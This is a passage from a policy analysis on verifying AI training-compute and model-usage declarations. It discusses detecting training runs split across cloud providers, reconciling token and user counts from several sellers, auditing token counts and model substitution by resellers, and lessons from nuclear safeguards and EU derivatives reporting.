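The last assumption defines what counts as success. Seferis and Fist aim to slow a secret run, not to make it impossible. They would consider a scheme effective if it forced the developer to take three years or more, because other models would have overtaken the result by then.

The procedure first sorts jobs. A job counts as training if the customer says so, or if it exceeds limits on total compute, the rate of computation and the bandwidth between machines. If it exceeds only one or two of these limits, it counts as "potentially training", and if it exceeds none, the procedure ignores it. The limit on total compute has to be far below the legal threshold, because a small job may be part of a large run. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, the suggested limit is 10^24.

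The next stage examines each customer's suspected training jobs over every possible stretch of time. It adds up jobs that ran one after another and checks their combined total and rate. For jobs that ran at the same time, it adds up only those that exchanged a large amount of data, because copies of a model in training have to exchange updates. A last check combines both methods. If any result is over the limit, an inspector investigates the customer.

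Seferis and Fist argue that disguising the work would not defeat the sorting stage, because a developer can add misleading activity to a job but cannot remove the computation that training requires. This is convincing for total compute, because the procedure calculates a job's theoretical compute from the chips' capacity and the time in use, so a disguise that slowed the training would increase the measured total. The argument is weaker for bandwidth, because the amount of communication needed depends on the training method.

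### False alarms and missing tests

Seferis and Fist do not give a figure for the rate limit, but say it should be low enough that a frontier model would take three to four years to train. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a period of three years, the limit comes to:

10^26 FLOP ÷ 94.6 million seconds ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP/s

About 2,700 H100s reach that rate at 40% utilisation. A company using that many to serve a popular product could come under suspicion without training anything. The check on totals would also flag some innocent customers. If a company trained twelve unrelated models one after another, each with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the procedure would add them up to 1.08 × 10^26 and recommend an inspection.

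Seferis and Fist accept false alarms in order to miss fewer real runs. They expect the burden to be modest because only a few companies can afford frontier training. That seems reasonable for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but not for the EU's threshold of 10^25, where the same calculation gives a rate limit of about 270 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, a customer could rent that many for $4.7 million a year. An authority would need a better way to choose which customers of this size to inspect.

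When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose that a verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate the site or company more closely, and only then demand more intrusive access. They reserve temporary shutdowns for extreme cases. If a verifier suspects that a training run was divided, it could first request job logs for the dates in question, which might settle many cases.

Seferis and Fist report no experiment, although they describe their analysis as a demonstration that the method works. They go through the scenarios they can think of and reason that the procedure would catch each one if the assumptions held. Other researchers have tested some components, such as grouping the chips that work on one job within a single platform and recognising training on a single chip. Those results provide little evidence on whether jobs can be linked across companies. Seferis and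 Fist also note that the public datasets for workload classification do not represent frontier training.

A realistic trial would not need a real violation. Several providers could supply old job records, and an independent team could add artificial divided runs, much as Acharya planted errors in simulated bills. The trial would show how many of the planted runs the procedure found and how many ordinary customers it flagged. The second number matters as much as the first because an authority has a limited number of inspectors.

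### How many providers could take part?

The assumption of fewer than ten capable providers and Copenhagen Economics' count of more than 100 could both be correct. The first includes only companies able to host a frontier run, while the second includes any company that sells compute for generative AI.

Even so, the smaller figure may now be too low. Anthropic's contracts show that large clusters exist outside the three biggest clouds, though some of its suppliers may not have enough connected chips for a frontier run.

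Each provider in a divided run has to host only a share of the work, so the providers to count are all those able to host a share, not just those able to host the entire run. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s at 40% utilisation, but a tenth of the work takes only 3,250, and many more companies may have that many. The number of providers able to host a share is probably between ten and a hundred, and it rises as the shares get smaller.

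Seferis and Fist say that the precise number of providers is not significant. A central body could add up a hundred reports as easily as ten, but full participation is harder to achieve with more providers, because each one has to measure jobs in the same way, use the same customer identifiers and file on time, possibly under a different country's laws. If a single provider stayed outside the scheme, the procedure could miss any share of a run that took place there.

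An authority could reduce the burden by requiring reports only from providers with more than a certain number of connected chips. It would have to base that number on the smallest share of a training run it wanted to detect. If it exempted every provider too small to host a complete run, it would exempt the companies that matter most for detecting structuring.

### Hidden owners, private clusters and scattered sites

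The procedure examines one customer at a time, so it depends on the step that matches accounts to their real owners. If two accounts belong to the same developer and nobody has connected them, the procedure never adds their jobs together. An authority could partly compensate by using providers' traffic records to look for large data transfers between different customers' jobs. The published procedure does not include this check, which would require every provider to reveal where its customers' data went.

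The procedure does not cover a developer's private clusters, because no cloud provider reports on them. Heim and colleagues also worry about cases where the developer and the compute provider are the same firm or close partners, since both may profit from a false report. They recommend extra outside scrutiny, including spot checks, a register of chip sales and, where necessary, direct inspections. Whole-site accounting is more useful here than searching for divided runs, because it starts from the chips and does not need an independent provider.

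Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting could help show who was responsible for a violation. If a provider is in a good position to notice a violation and reports it, the provider is probably not complicit, whereas silence would be suspicious. In a case of structuring, it would often be unfair to suspect a provider for its silence, because an innocent provider that hosted a tenth of a run might have seen nothing worth reporting.

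Seferis and Fist themselves consider the most serious weakness to be training spread over many sites that exchange little data. Normally, after each training step, the sites would exchange an amount of data comparable to the model's size. The experiments they cite reduced this traffic about 500-fold, but only with models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, on four servers with eight H100s each. They argue that even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave a large and regular flow of data at frontier scale. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a single exchange at two bytes per parameter would be about 810 gigabytes.

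They also argue that a training run should not normally exchange data with the outside world, so any such traffic would be suspicious. That assumption is no longer safe. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Anthropic says Project Rainier spans more than one site. Heavy traffic between two sites can still show that their jobs belong together, but the authority would then have to check whether the developer had declared them as one run.

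If sites could train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end, there might be too little traffic between them to detect. Seferis and Fist regard this as the one case that would defeat their method, and think detecting it might require verification features in the chips themselves. Using evidence from 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicted that training over scattered sites would become practical. It gives the example of 100,000 chips divided among 20 sites, and argues that a government determined to break a treaty could accept a 30% increase in cost. A commercial developer would have less reason to pay that much to avoid a reporting duty.

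Improvements in training methods create a further problem for any fixed limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model after three years with about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. An authority concerned with what models can do would have to keep lowering its limits, which would mean monitoring smaller clusters and investigating more customers. This would not be necessary if the authority only had to enforce a threshold fixed in law.

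### Evidence from outside the compute records

A model's performance can suggest that its developer used more compute than it declared. Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but its model performs as well as models that needed 10^26 FLOP a year earlier. If efficiency improved threefold over that year, the model should have needed about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly four times the declared amount. A better method, or training on a stronger model's answers, could also explain the gap, but the authority would have good reason to ask for the records behind the declared figure.

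This check requires access to the model, or at least visible effects of its use. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, outsiders could probably often judge the capability of widely used systems by testing them or observing their economic impact. It would be harder to notice a model that a developer used only for its own AI research or for cyber operations.

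Financial records can reveal a supplier that the developer left out of its declaration, because somebody has to pay for the chips, electricity or rented hours. Baker and colleagues class financial audits as a supplementary check, since a company can forge documents. They also suggest checking whether the declared activities make sense for the business. For example, a leading AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations would need to explain why.

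Employees may know about a run that no record reveals. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited in the technical reports for three model families: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably omit many others who might notice something, such as staff who maintain data centres, negotiate contracts or pay invoices. When a developer divides a run among providers, each provider's employees may know only about their own share. But some of the developer's engineers must know how the parts fit together, and its finance staff may see bills from every provider.

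Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send relevant employees to a verifier's office, so that a whistleblower's visit would not stand out. There, employees could compare the company's declarations with what they know of its work. An employee who had never heard of structuring could still point out that a declaration omitted a cluster they had used. Financial rewards might also encourage disclosures. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

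Whistleblowing needs little new technology, but nobody can be sure how often it would work. A developer could tell only a few loyal employees about a run, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of engineers that a project needs. But people would probably still build and maintain the data centres.

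## How can usage declarations be checked when a model is sold through several channels?

An authority has more sources for checking usage than for checking training. Training leaves records with the developer and a limited number of suppliers. Once a model is on sale, every company that sells access to it also has records, as do customers who pay by usage. However, sellers count different things, and two of them may count the same sale.

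### What counts as usage?

An authority could count users, requests, tokens or the compute spent on serving the model. Of these, current rules use only the number of users:

| Measure | Role in current rules | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registered business users | Criterion in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act | Counts access, not use |
| Registered end users | Criterion in Annex XIII | One person may have accounts with several sellers |
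| Monthly users of a service | Published under the Digital Services Act | Covers a service, not a model |
| Requests | None | One request may involve ten tokens or a million |
| Tokens | None | Sellers differ over which tokens to count |
| Serving compute | None | Depends on the model's size and on utilisation |

Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider before it designates a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, and usage is only part of that list. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), for example, argues that the Commission could designate a biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP, partly because the annex mentions biological sequences.

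A model is presumed to have high market impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, whether or not they use it. The annex sets no figure for end users. If a tenth of the more than 100,000 customers who use Claude through Bedrock were EU businesses, that channel alone would meet the threshold.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes counting the people who interact with a model. Every month, each company that serves the model would report how many registered users had sent it more than a set number of requests. For services without registration, the company would count IP addresses, which identify internet connections. It would separately count customers who connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API).

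The authority would then add up the reports for each model. Röttger and colleagues expect that only companies with thousands of users would have to report, and that there would be hundreds of them. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

API counts can be far too low, because one customer may run an app with a million users. The proposal therefore has the app's owner report its users as well, but the authority would still miss users of the many apps too small to report.

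### Why user numbers cannot simply be added

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app has more than 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). The sum of 2.2 billion may overstate the total because many people may use both companies' products, or understate it because the weekly figure leaves out people who use OpenAI's products less often. Neither figure is for a single model.

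Users can also be double counted when several companies sell the same model. If a developer's own app has 8 million EU users and a cloud company's service has 3 million, the model has between 8 and 11 million EU users, depending on how many people use both. An authority with a threshold of 10 million could not tell from these figures whether the model had crossed it. Röttger and colleagues consider the effect of such double counting negligible, but they offer no measurements. The effect could matter if many people use the model through one company at work and another at home.

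Sellers would have to compare customer lists to remove the duplicates. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats account identifiers, and usually IP addresses, as personal data, and it limits companies to the data they need for a stated purpose. Replacing names with codes may not avoid these rules if someone can link the codes back to people. An authority can match business customers by company registration number, so the 10,000-business criterion is easier to check than a count of individuals.

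### Reconciling tokens from three sellers

Token counts avoid the problem of overlapping users, because two purchases by the same person involve different tokens. But two companies can still report the same tokens. In an invented example, a developer declares that its model processed 80 trillion tokens in six months, of which it sold 50 trillion directly. Two cloud companies that resell the model declare 20 trillion and 15 trillion.

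Adding the three declarations gives 115 trillion. This is 35 trillion more than the developer's total, because the developer has already included sales through the clouds. Adding only the developer's direct sales to the clouds' figures gives 85 trillion:

| Calculation | Trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| All three declarations: 80 + 20 + 15 | 115 |
| Each seller's own sales: 50 + 20 + 15 | 85 |
| Developer's declared total | 80 |
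| Difference to explain | 5 |

An authority should ask each company to report its own sales, and check the figures against the developer's total. This check is weaker if the developer copied its figure for cloud sales from the cloud providers' reports, since both would contain the same errors. The AI Office might still have to rely on the developer for the cloud providers' figures, because Article 91 does not cover resellers.

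The remaining 5 trillion could come from different cut-offs or different definitions. When many requests begin with the same text, a seller can process that text once and store the result in a cache. Some companies may count these cached tokens every time, while others count only newly processed ones. Failed calls that the customer's software repeats can cause a similar difference. If the companies divided their figures into categories, the gap might look like this:

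| Tokens sold through the clouds, in trillions | Developer | Clouds |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 12 | 12 |
| Cached input | Not counted | 4 |
| Hidden reasoning | 16 | 16 |
| Visible answers | 2 | 2 |
| Failed calls later repeated | Not counted | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 35 |

Hidden reasoning is text that a model produces while working out its answer, which the seller charges for but does not show. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that it often contains at least ten times as many tokens as the answer. A company that left out all its hidden reasoning would usually create a gap much larger than 5 trillion tokens.

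Some evidence suggests that sellers report cached tokens very differently. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, sent the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o model through the official service and ten resellers. All eleven reported about 140,000 input tokens. The official service reported 67,705 of these as cached, three resellers reported between 3,685 and 31,256, and seven reported none. An authority that counted only uncached input would count about twice as many tokens from each of those seven as from OpenAI.

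Companies could avoid double counting by giving each call an identifier that they all record. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of such a system for checking bills. The customer's software, the reseller and the company running the model sign linked records of each call, and an auditor checks that every accepted call has exactly one receipt. A repeated call gets a new identifier but stays linked to the original attempt.

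With signed receipts, the prototype ran at 94% to 107% of normal speed across five models. It rejected all 1,600 false records in one set of tests. An authority could use the same identifiers to count each call once, whichever company reported it, but would still miss calls that nobody reported.

### Comparing tokens with serving compute

The authority can also check whether the declared tokens are plausible for the hardware. Processing a token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter the model uses. If the model in the example uses 100 billion parameters per token, the developer's total implies:

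2 × 10^11 parameters × 8 × 10^13 tokens = 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, this would take about 11 million H100-hours. Chips often achieve much lower utilisation when serving users, because they spend much of their time moving data from memory. At 10%, the same tokens would take 45 million hours. Cached tokens require little new arithmetic, so if 20 of the 80 trillion were cached, the estimate would fall to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

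This comparison is too rough to explain a gap of 5 trillion tokens, which represents only about 1 × 10^24 FLOP, but it could reveal a large omission. If compute providers' records showed 100 million hours of serving, the declared tokens could account for those hours only if utilisation were as low as 4.5%. The auditor would then have good reason to look for undeclared usage, or for training that the developer had described as serving.

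Token records could also help check a developer's training declaration. In the earlier example with three compute providers, the developer said it had used 6.8 million hours to serve models. In that time, a model of this size could process about 48 trillion tokens at 40% utilisation, or 12 trillion at 10%. If sellers had recorded only 2 trillion, the developer's claim would be hard to believe.

### Can an auditor trust the token counts?

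Most research on token counts concerns overcharging. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that charging by the token gives sellers a reason to report too many tokens, and recommends charging by the character instead. A developer that wanted to stay below a usage threshold would have a reason to report too few. An auditor can use these opposing incentives by requiring companies to calculate their declarations from their bills, so that they could not understate their usage without contradicting what they had charged.

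Bills are less useful for fixed-price subscriptions, and they can mislead an auditor who estimates usage from revenue. Lin and colleagues found that eight of the ten resellers charged what their published prices and reported token counts implied, but the other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more.

Even visible text has no single token count, because a model can split the same words into tokens in several ways. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) propose that an auditor send a series of questions and compare each reported count with the average number of tokens the model would use for that answer. The auditor adds up the evidence after each answer and stops once the evidence is strong enough to show overcounting.

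An auditor cannot recount hidden reasoning tokens without seeing them. Sun and colleagues propose that the seller prepare numerical fingerprints of the hidden tokens, and that the auditor inspect a sample to check how many tokens there are and whether they relate to the answer. In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead train a model to estimate the length of the reasoning from the question and answer.

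| Audit | Access needed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Artola Velasco and colleagues | The model's probabilities for each next token | Detected overcounting within about 70 answers, with false alarms below 5% |
| Sun and colleagues | Fingerprints prepared by the seller | Detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but only 40.1% when 10% of the tokens were false |
| Wang and colleagues | Questions, answers and sample data from the seller | With one version, 59% to 87% of estimates were within 33% of the true count, and totals were wrong by 6% to 14% |

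The researchers tested these methods with open-weight models, which anyone can download, so they knew the true counts. The gap in the example, 5 trillion, is about 6% of 85 trillion, and the errors in the last row are about that large or larger. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later showed that a dishonest seller could evade all three audits, because the company under audit supplies the evidence.

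False token counts leave no trace in a model's answers, so testing a service from outside will not reveal them. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an auditor pose as an ordinary customer and then require the seller to prove that it processed those requests honestly. If a seller cheated on 10% of requests and the test caught only 1% of the dishonest ones it examined, about 3,000 requests would give a 95% chance of detection. The prototype slowed the service by about 1%.

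The time needed to produce such proofs varies greatly. *TensorCommitments* (2026) compares several methods on a model with 13 billion parameters that took about ten seconds to answer. One method needed 803 seconds to produce a proof, while the paper's own method needed about 0.1 seconds but did not prove that the whole computation was correct. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a proof for closed commercial models that would also cover hidden instructions and hidden reasoning.

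All of these methods need the seller's cooperation. This is a serious obstacle for a customer, but less of one for an authority that can legally require it. Some audits also need the text of past requests, which a seller may have deleted to protect its customers' privacy. An auditor can avoid this problem by sending its own requests, but these show only how the seller behaves during the audit, so the auditor cannot use them to recount earlier sales.

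### Did customers get the declared model?

A reseller may advertise one model but answer some requests with another, usually a cheaper one. The reseller's declaration would then overstate usage of the advertised model and leave out usage of the other.

There is good evidence that some unofficial resellers serve a different model from the one they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. Of 24 models sold by three of the services, 11 failed a test that compares a model's answers with the known response patterns of different models. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service but about 37% through the resellers.

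These tests are probabilistic, and the results do not apply to the other 14 services or to official channels such as the large clouds, which the researchers excluded. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, so an authority would struggle to obtain declarations from them. If a service passes requests to the real model through an ordinary account, the developer will record the tokens but may count thousands of people as one user.

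Some resellers may substitute another model only part of the time. When Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5, their classifier attributed 97% of answers from the official service to that model. For the nine resellers that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) goes further by estimating what share of requests went to a substitute model. Its method, IRIS, repeatedly asks a service for random numbers or strings. Different models produce different biases in these answers, which help to identify them. For pairs of models that differed enough for the method to work, IRIS detected 85% of cases in which a substitute answered 30% of requests, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests. When the substitute was a known model, IRIS estimated its share to within four percentage points.

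An authority could use such an estimate to correct a declaration. If a cloud company declared 20 trillion tokens but a substitute model had handled 30% of them, the declared model would have processed only 14 trillion. The correction would be less accurate if the substitute received mainly short requests, because IRIS estimates the share of requests, not the share of tokens.

A positive result can occur even when two companies serve the same model. IRIS flagged 14 of 15 such pairs because the companies ran the model with different software or numerical precision. An authority would have to decide whether a compressed version still counted as the declared model.

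The auditor also needs access to the real model to compare answers. IRIS requires a trusted service that runs it. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) can detect compressed or altered versions of a model, but it requires an authentic copy. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), another test that relies on the original model had a median detection rate of 77.4% with about ten answers per question.

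An auditor can test resellers of a closed model by comparing their services with the developer's own. This doesn't work for testing the developer, because an auditor without a copy of the model can only see whether the developer's service has changed over time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that a dishonest seller might recognise an auditor's questions and treat them differently, so the auditor should make them resemble ordinary requests.

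### Models that people run themselves

The developer of an open-weight model has no record of how it is used on other people's machines, so the authority can't check resellers' figures against the developer's total, as it did in the example. It can still collect reports from companies that sell access to the model. Röttger and colleagues would also include companies that run such a model for their own staff, if enough people use it.

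Hosts too small to report could together leave a large gap in the user count. If the reporting threshold were 1,000 users and 2,000 hosts had 900 users each, the authority would miss up to 1.8 million people. Röttger and colleagues expect a few large companies to serve most users, which would make the gap less important, but they acknowledge that little public information is available about this. They leave out individuals who run a model only for themselves, because they expect there to be few of them and consider reporting impractical.

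Download counts are a poor measure of usage, because a company may download a model once and serve a million people with it, while a researcher may download it ten times and hardly use it. Surveys are also limited, because people usually know which product they use but not the exact model behind it.

Compute providers' records can show that a customer is serving a model, but rarely which one. If the user owns the hardware, even these records may not exist.

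An inspector who knows how many chips a company has also cannot tell how many tokens it processed without knowing which model it ran. In a year, 1,000 H100s at 10% utilisation could process about 16 trillion tokens with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, or 160 trillion with one that uses 10 billion.

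## What do nuclear safeguards and financial reporting show about matching separate reports?

Nuclear inspectors and financial regulators have spent decades comparing reports that different parties file about the same event, and people who design AI rules often borrow from them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) bases its scheme for checking cloud customers on the rules for banks. Avellar and Grunewald would have an auditor follow a sample of AI chips from seller to data centre, comparing shipping documents with the receiving warehouse's records, which is similar to what nuclear inspectors do with uranium. The nuclear and financial systems have had mixed results, and some of their successes depend on conditions that do not hold for compute.

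### Matching a shipment with its receipt

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Each country divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas", and site operators report, through their government, every batch of material that enters or leaves an area. A shipment between two areas so produces two reports, which the IAEA compares. Its safeguards glossary calls this "transit matching". Twice a year the agency sends governments the results and asks about any transfers it could not match.

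The receiver first reports the sender's weight, even if it measures a different one. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook*, it then reports the difference as a separate entry, dated the day it found the difference. If the sender declared 100 kg of uranium oxide in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, the receiver reports a receipt of 100 kg and a "shipper/receiver difference" of 5 kg. The IAEA can then match both reports to the same drum before any dispute about its weight.

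Compute reports could work the same way. A developer would enter the provider's figure for accelerator-hours under the provider's reference number and record any disagreement separately. If it entered only its own figure, an authority might not be able to tell a disputed bill from two different contracts.

Nuclear reports also carry a code showing whether the operator measured the material or copied the figures from elsewhere. Compute declarations need a similar label, because an auditor could otherwise mistake a copied figure for independent confirmation. Under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules, for example, an American company that receives certain nuclear material from abroad completes both the supplier's and the receiver's parts of the form, so an auditor can't check the foreign supplier's own records by comparing the two parts.

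*Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) reported that the IAEA received reports of about 500,000 transfers a year. Its software matched about 95% of transfers within a country but only 25% of those between countries, and staff had to examine the rest by hand. One reason for the low match rate between countries was that countries with nuclear weapons report some transfers voluntarily, so the sender might report a shipment when the receiver did not. These countries' reports could also leave out details the software needed.

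An unmatched transfer is therefore usually a clerical problem, not a missing shipment, but it can take a long time to clear up. Gilligan and colleagues warned governments against leaving cases open for "months, years, or even decades", and concluded that inaccurate reports caused more delay than late ones. The matching rates are ten years old and may have improved, but the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) was still helping the IAEA to understand differences between British sites' records and the accounting reports, according to its *Safeguards annual report 2025*.

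The gap between 95% and 25% suggests that reports on compute may be hard to match across countries. Transfers within a country follow one authority's rules, but if a developer rented chips in several countries, the reports would follow several authorities' rules. Gilligan and colleagues recommended that trading partners agree to notify each other of shipments and confirm receipts, and that the IAEA publish the number of unmatched transfers by country. Authorities could take both steps for compute.

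### Material unaccounted for

Matching covers only what moves between sites. To check what happened inside a site, the operator periodically measures its stock and compares it with its books. The difference is "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

At a site that handles only sealed items, such as fuel assemblies, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure is a sign of a mistake or missing material. At a plant that processes powders, liquids or gases, MUF is almost never zero because every measurement has some error. The IAEA compares MUF with the expected measurement error.

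In an invented example, a uranium fuel factory starts the year with 100 tonnes, receives 500 and ships 480. It should have 120 tonnes left, but staff measure only 118, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 tonnes. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of 0.3% for this type of plant, or 1.5 tonnes when applied to the 500 tonnes received. An inspector would accept the 2-tonne gap as measurement error whether the limit was two standard deviations (3 tonnes) or three (4.5 tonnes).

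The expected error varies greatly with the type of plant:

| Type of plant | Expected standard deviation | Limit per tonne at two standard deviations | Limit per tonne at three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 4 kg | 6 kg |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 6 kg | 9 kg |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 10 kg | 15 kg |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% | 16 kg | 24 kg |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 20 kg | 30 kg |
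| Separate scrap storage | 4% | 80 kg | 120 kg |
| Separate waste storage | 25% | 500 kg | 750 kg |

If errors follow a normal distribution, the lower limit raises a false alarm in about 5% of honest balances and the higher one in about 0.3%. But the higher limit lets a larger theft go unnoticed.

ONR's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2024/25* reports an apparent loss of 5.605 tonnes of uranium at the Capenhurst site of the uranium company Urenco. The apparent loss at one of the site's plants was larger than measurement error could explain, which prompted an investigation. The investigation accounted for all the material, traced the discrepancy partly to the plant's operating processes, and led to changes in those processes and in the stocktake.

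ONR's *Capenhurst Works (UUK)* (2026) describes an October 2025 inspection of how the plant took stock and set the "action level", the limit for its inventory difference. The inspectors gave its material balance a green rating. According to ONR's *Springfields Works* (2026), inspectors at another site found that weighing scales were unsuitable and that the standards behind its error estimates lacked justification, but they judged both shortfalls minor. These checks matter because an operator that exaggerates its measurement error can leave more material unexplained. Similarly, a compute provider that exaggerated its uncertainty about utilisation could leave more compute unexplained.

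Inspectors can also add up the gaps over several years to look for consistent errors. In figures a minister gave Parliament (Hansard (1994)), the yearly plutonium balance at the Sellafield reprocessing site ranged from an apparent loss of 1.5 kg to an apparent gain of 9.1 kg between 1982–83 and 1988–89, and the total over those seven years was an apparent gain of 21.5 kg. Random errors tend to cancel out over time, so a run of gains may mean that some instrument or method consistently reads high or low. An authority could likewise add up a compute provider's residuals over several periods to look for a default utilisation rate that is consistently too high or too low.

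An operator can try to hide a theft within the expected measurement error, which the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). This is more likely to succeed in larger plants with poorer measurements. The operator can also write material off as waste or unavoidable loss to bring the balance closer to zero, so inspectors have to verify these entries too. In compute accounting, a provider could similarly hide usage by reporting it as idle time, failed runs or recomputation.

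Inspectors can correct a false figure long after an operator declared it, because the material still exists. In March 2022 the IAEA checked uranium that an Iranian laboratory had sent to a conversion plant and found less than the 302.7 kg Iran had declared. Iran's first revised reports did not resolve the difference. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024), Iran corrected its records in February 2024 to show that waste from the laboratory had contained less uranium than it had declared in 2003–2004.

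### Two reports of every derivatives trade

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of gas. When two companies in the EU enter into one, the law generally makes both responsible for reporting it to a trade repository by the end of the next business day. The repository is a company that stores the reports, compares them and passes them to the authorities. Both reports carry the same unique trade identifier.

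The repository first pairs the two reports using the identifier, then checks whether their contents, such as the price and amount, match. If it cannot pair a report, the other party may have failed to file or used a different identifier. If paired reports do not match, the parties have described the same trade differently.

The system is enormous. In 2025 it covered 13.8 billion events in the life of derivatives contracts, according to ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data webinar* (2026). ESMA is the European Securities and Markets Authority, which monitors the quality of the reports. Its published figures show both how poor the data was and how much it improved:

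| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives reports without a pair | About 30% in mid-2024 | About 10–12% at the end of 2025 |
| Derivatives reports that repositories rejected | About 20% when a new format began in 2024 | 1–2.5% in February 2025 |
| Unpaired identifiers in securities financing | About 40% in mid-2023 | 35% at the end of 2024 |

The first row comes from ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026), and the second from ESMA's *Webinar 2024 Report on quality and use of data presentation* (2025). The third row covers securities financing (loans of securities and similar transactions), which has a separate reporting system, and comes from a summary of ESMA's findings by the data company S&P Global (2025). These are pairing rates, so they do not show how often paired reports agreed. ESMA wrote that matching problems persisted in 2025 for securities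 financing.

A common format alone did not make reports agree. According to S&P Global, by the end of February 2025 repositories were rejecting only 0.0047% of derivatives files because of their format. Yet at the end of 2025, about one report in ten still had no pair. Changing the format also required companies to upgrade about 12 million open trades.

ESMA attributes much of the later improvement to persistent follow-up. In one exercise, it asked 18 national authorities to contact 86 companies about 228 reporting problems. A year later, the number of faulty records had fallen by at least half for 149 of the problems (65%). Data quality was improving across the market at the same time, so some of these companies would probably have improved anyway. In 2024, authorities across the EU imposed only one fine for breaches of this reporting duty, of €90,000, so heavy fines are unlikely to explain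 the improvement.

When two reports disagree, ESMA cannot tell in advance which party is wrong, so it has to involve both parties and, in a cross-border trade, both national authorities. An authority that found a gap between the hours reported by a developer and by a provider would have the same problem. Companies may also delegate their reporting. If both parties use the same firm, or one party files for both, the two reports will agree even when whoever filed them made a mistake.

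In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission generally requires only one party to report a swap, the main type of derivative it oversees. If only one of the parties is a registered dealer, the dealer reports. The dealer must regularly compare its open swaps with the repository's records, and the other party must tell the dealer about any errors it discovers. This avoids the work of pairing reports, but if the dealer leaves out a trade, the regulator has no report from the other party to reveal the omission.

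For compute, reports from providers alone might be enough for routine customers. A second report from the developer would be worth the effort for the largest training runs, because an omission could determine whether a model is counted as crossing a threshold.

In June 2025, ESMA asked for evidence on two broad options for making EU reporting of derivatives, securities financing and other financial transactions less burdensome. The first would remove duplication between the reporting systems, and the second would have companies report each piece of information once for all of them. In its May 2026 report, ESMA still expected to publish its conclusions that year. Both parties to a transaction could still report it under the second option. The other party's report provides a check, while a company sending the same data to two systems adds little new evidence.

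ESMA has already simplified how it calculates market thresholds for shares. It used to collect separate totals of share trading, but in February 2026 it published thresholds calculated from individual transaction reports, after removing duplicates by a single method. Several of the results were the same for more than 90% of shares, though the threshold for large trades in non-European shares changed noticeably. The switch is encouraging for compute reconciliation because it shows that an authority can centrally remove duplicates from a very large set of individual records.

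### Adding up cash at one bank

US banks must report a customer's cash transactions above a threshold that has long been $10,000. A bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than the threshold in one business day. It adds up deposits and withdrawals separately, and counts a weekend deposit on the next business day.

Suppose a customer deposits $4,000 at each of three branches of the same bank in one day. The bank has to combine the deposits and report $12,000. If the customer uses three different banks, each sees only $4,000 and has nothing to report under this rule. A central database would not help, because none of the banks would have filed a report. Regulators therefore also rely on reports of suspicious behaviour and on information sharing between banks.

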